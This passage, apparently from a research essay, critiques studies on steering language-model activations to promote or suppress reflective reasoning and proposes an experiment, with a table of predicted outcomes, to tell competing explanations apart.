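| Suppressing the least important numbers | 73.4% | 71.6% | 53.1% |
| Steering the most important numbers | 75.6% | 82.8% | 53.3% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that promotion consistently works better than suppression, and say this is because models choose words mainly by raising the scores of good candidates rather than lowering those of bad ones. If that also applied to reflection, making "Wait" more likely should be easier than making it less likely.

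But the two methods aren't opposites, because suppression was applied to the least informative numbers rather than the most harmful ones. The method called promotion also pushes numbers the other way if they tend to be higher for wrong answers. Its advantage on WinoGrande is only about two questions out of 1,267. The study shows that suppression doesn't always affect accuracy more than promotion does, but it provides little evidence about reflection.

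### Is reflection like human thought in this respect?

Chang and colleagues write that their result "reflects human cognition", on the grounds that people find it easier to suppress thought than to start reflecting again. They cite no experiment with people to support this. The comparison also combines giving a quick answer without checking it, which is easy, with deliberately not thinking about something, which can be hard, as when someone tries to stop worrying.

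Steering a model is not much like a person suppressing or starting reflection. The researchers change the model's activations from outside, so the model doesn't have to make an effort to hold back a thought. They also describe reflection as requiring "additional cognitive effort", but a model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether it is checking its work or finishing. Reflection takes more computation in total because it uses more tokens, and each token is another chance to make a mistake. This is a reason to expect suppressing and inducing reflection to affect accuracy differently, even if models don't resemble people.

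### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could cut off a reasoning model's solutions at points where it has proposed an answer and has about a 50% chance of reconsidering it. Half of the proposed answers should be right and half wrong. They should select these points with one set of samples and measure the starting rates of reconsidering with another, because some points will look balanced only by chance. A base model could continue the same texts from points where its own chance of reconsidering is also close to 50%.

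Researchers would then add and subtract the same vector at the same tokens, using a range of strengths, and compare the effects with those of random vectors of equal length. They would steer only one token in some runs and steer throughout in others. In a separate set of runs, they would remove the vector's direction instead of subtracting the vector.

Researchers would need to measure reflection, response length and accuracy separately. People or another language model could judge whether the model rechecked its work, without relying on words such as "Wait". The output limit should be high enough that few responses reach it, and researchers should measure the length of reflective text separately from the rest. For accuracy, they would count how many wrong answers the model corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

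| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Extra reflection is less useful | Equal changes in reflection, but fewer corrections gained than lost |
| Scores had unequal room | The difference disappears once the starting rates match |
| The text works against a brief push | The difference shrinks with continuous steering |
| Defaults are easier to reach | More strengths work towards stopping in the base model and towards reflecting in the reasoning model |
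| Several signals can trigger reflection | Adding the direction induces reflection, but removing it leaves much of it in place |

Yan and colleagues counted reflective and other tokens separately when steering away from reflection. Repeating that count at +0.48 would take little new work and would show whether the larger upward change in length comes from reflection or from the rest of the text.
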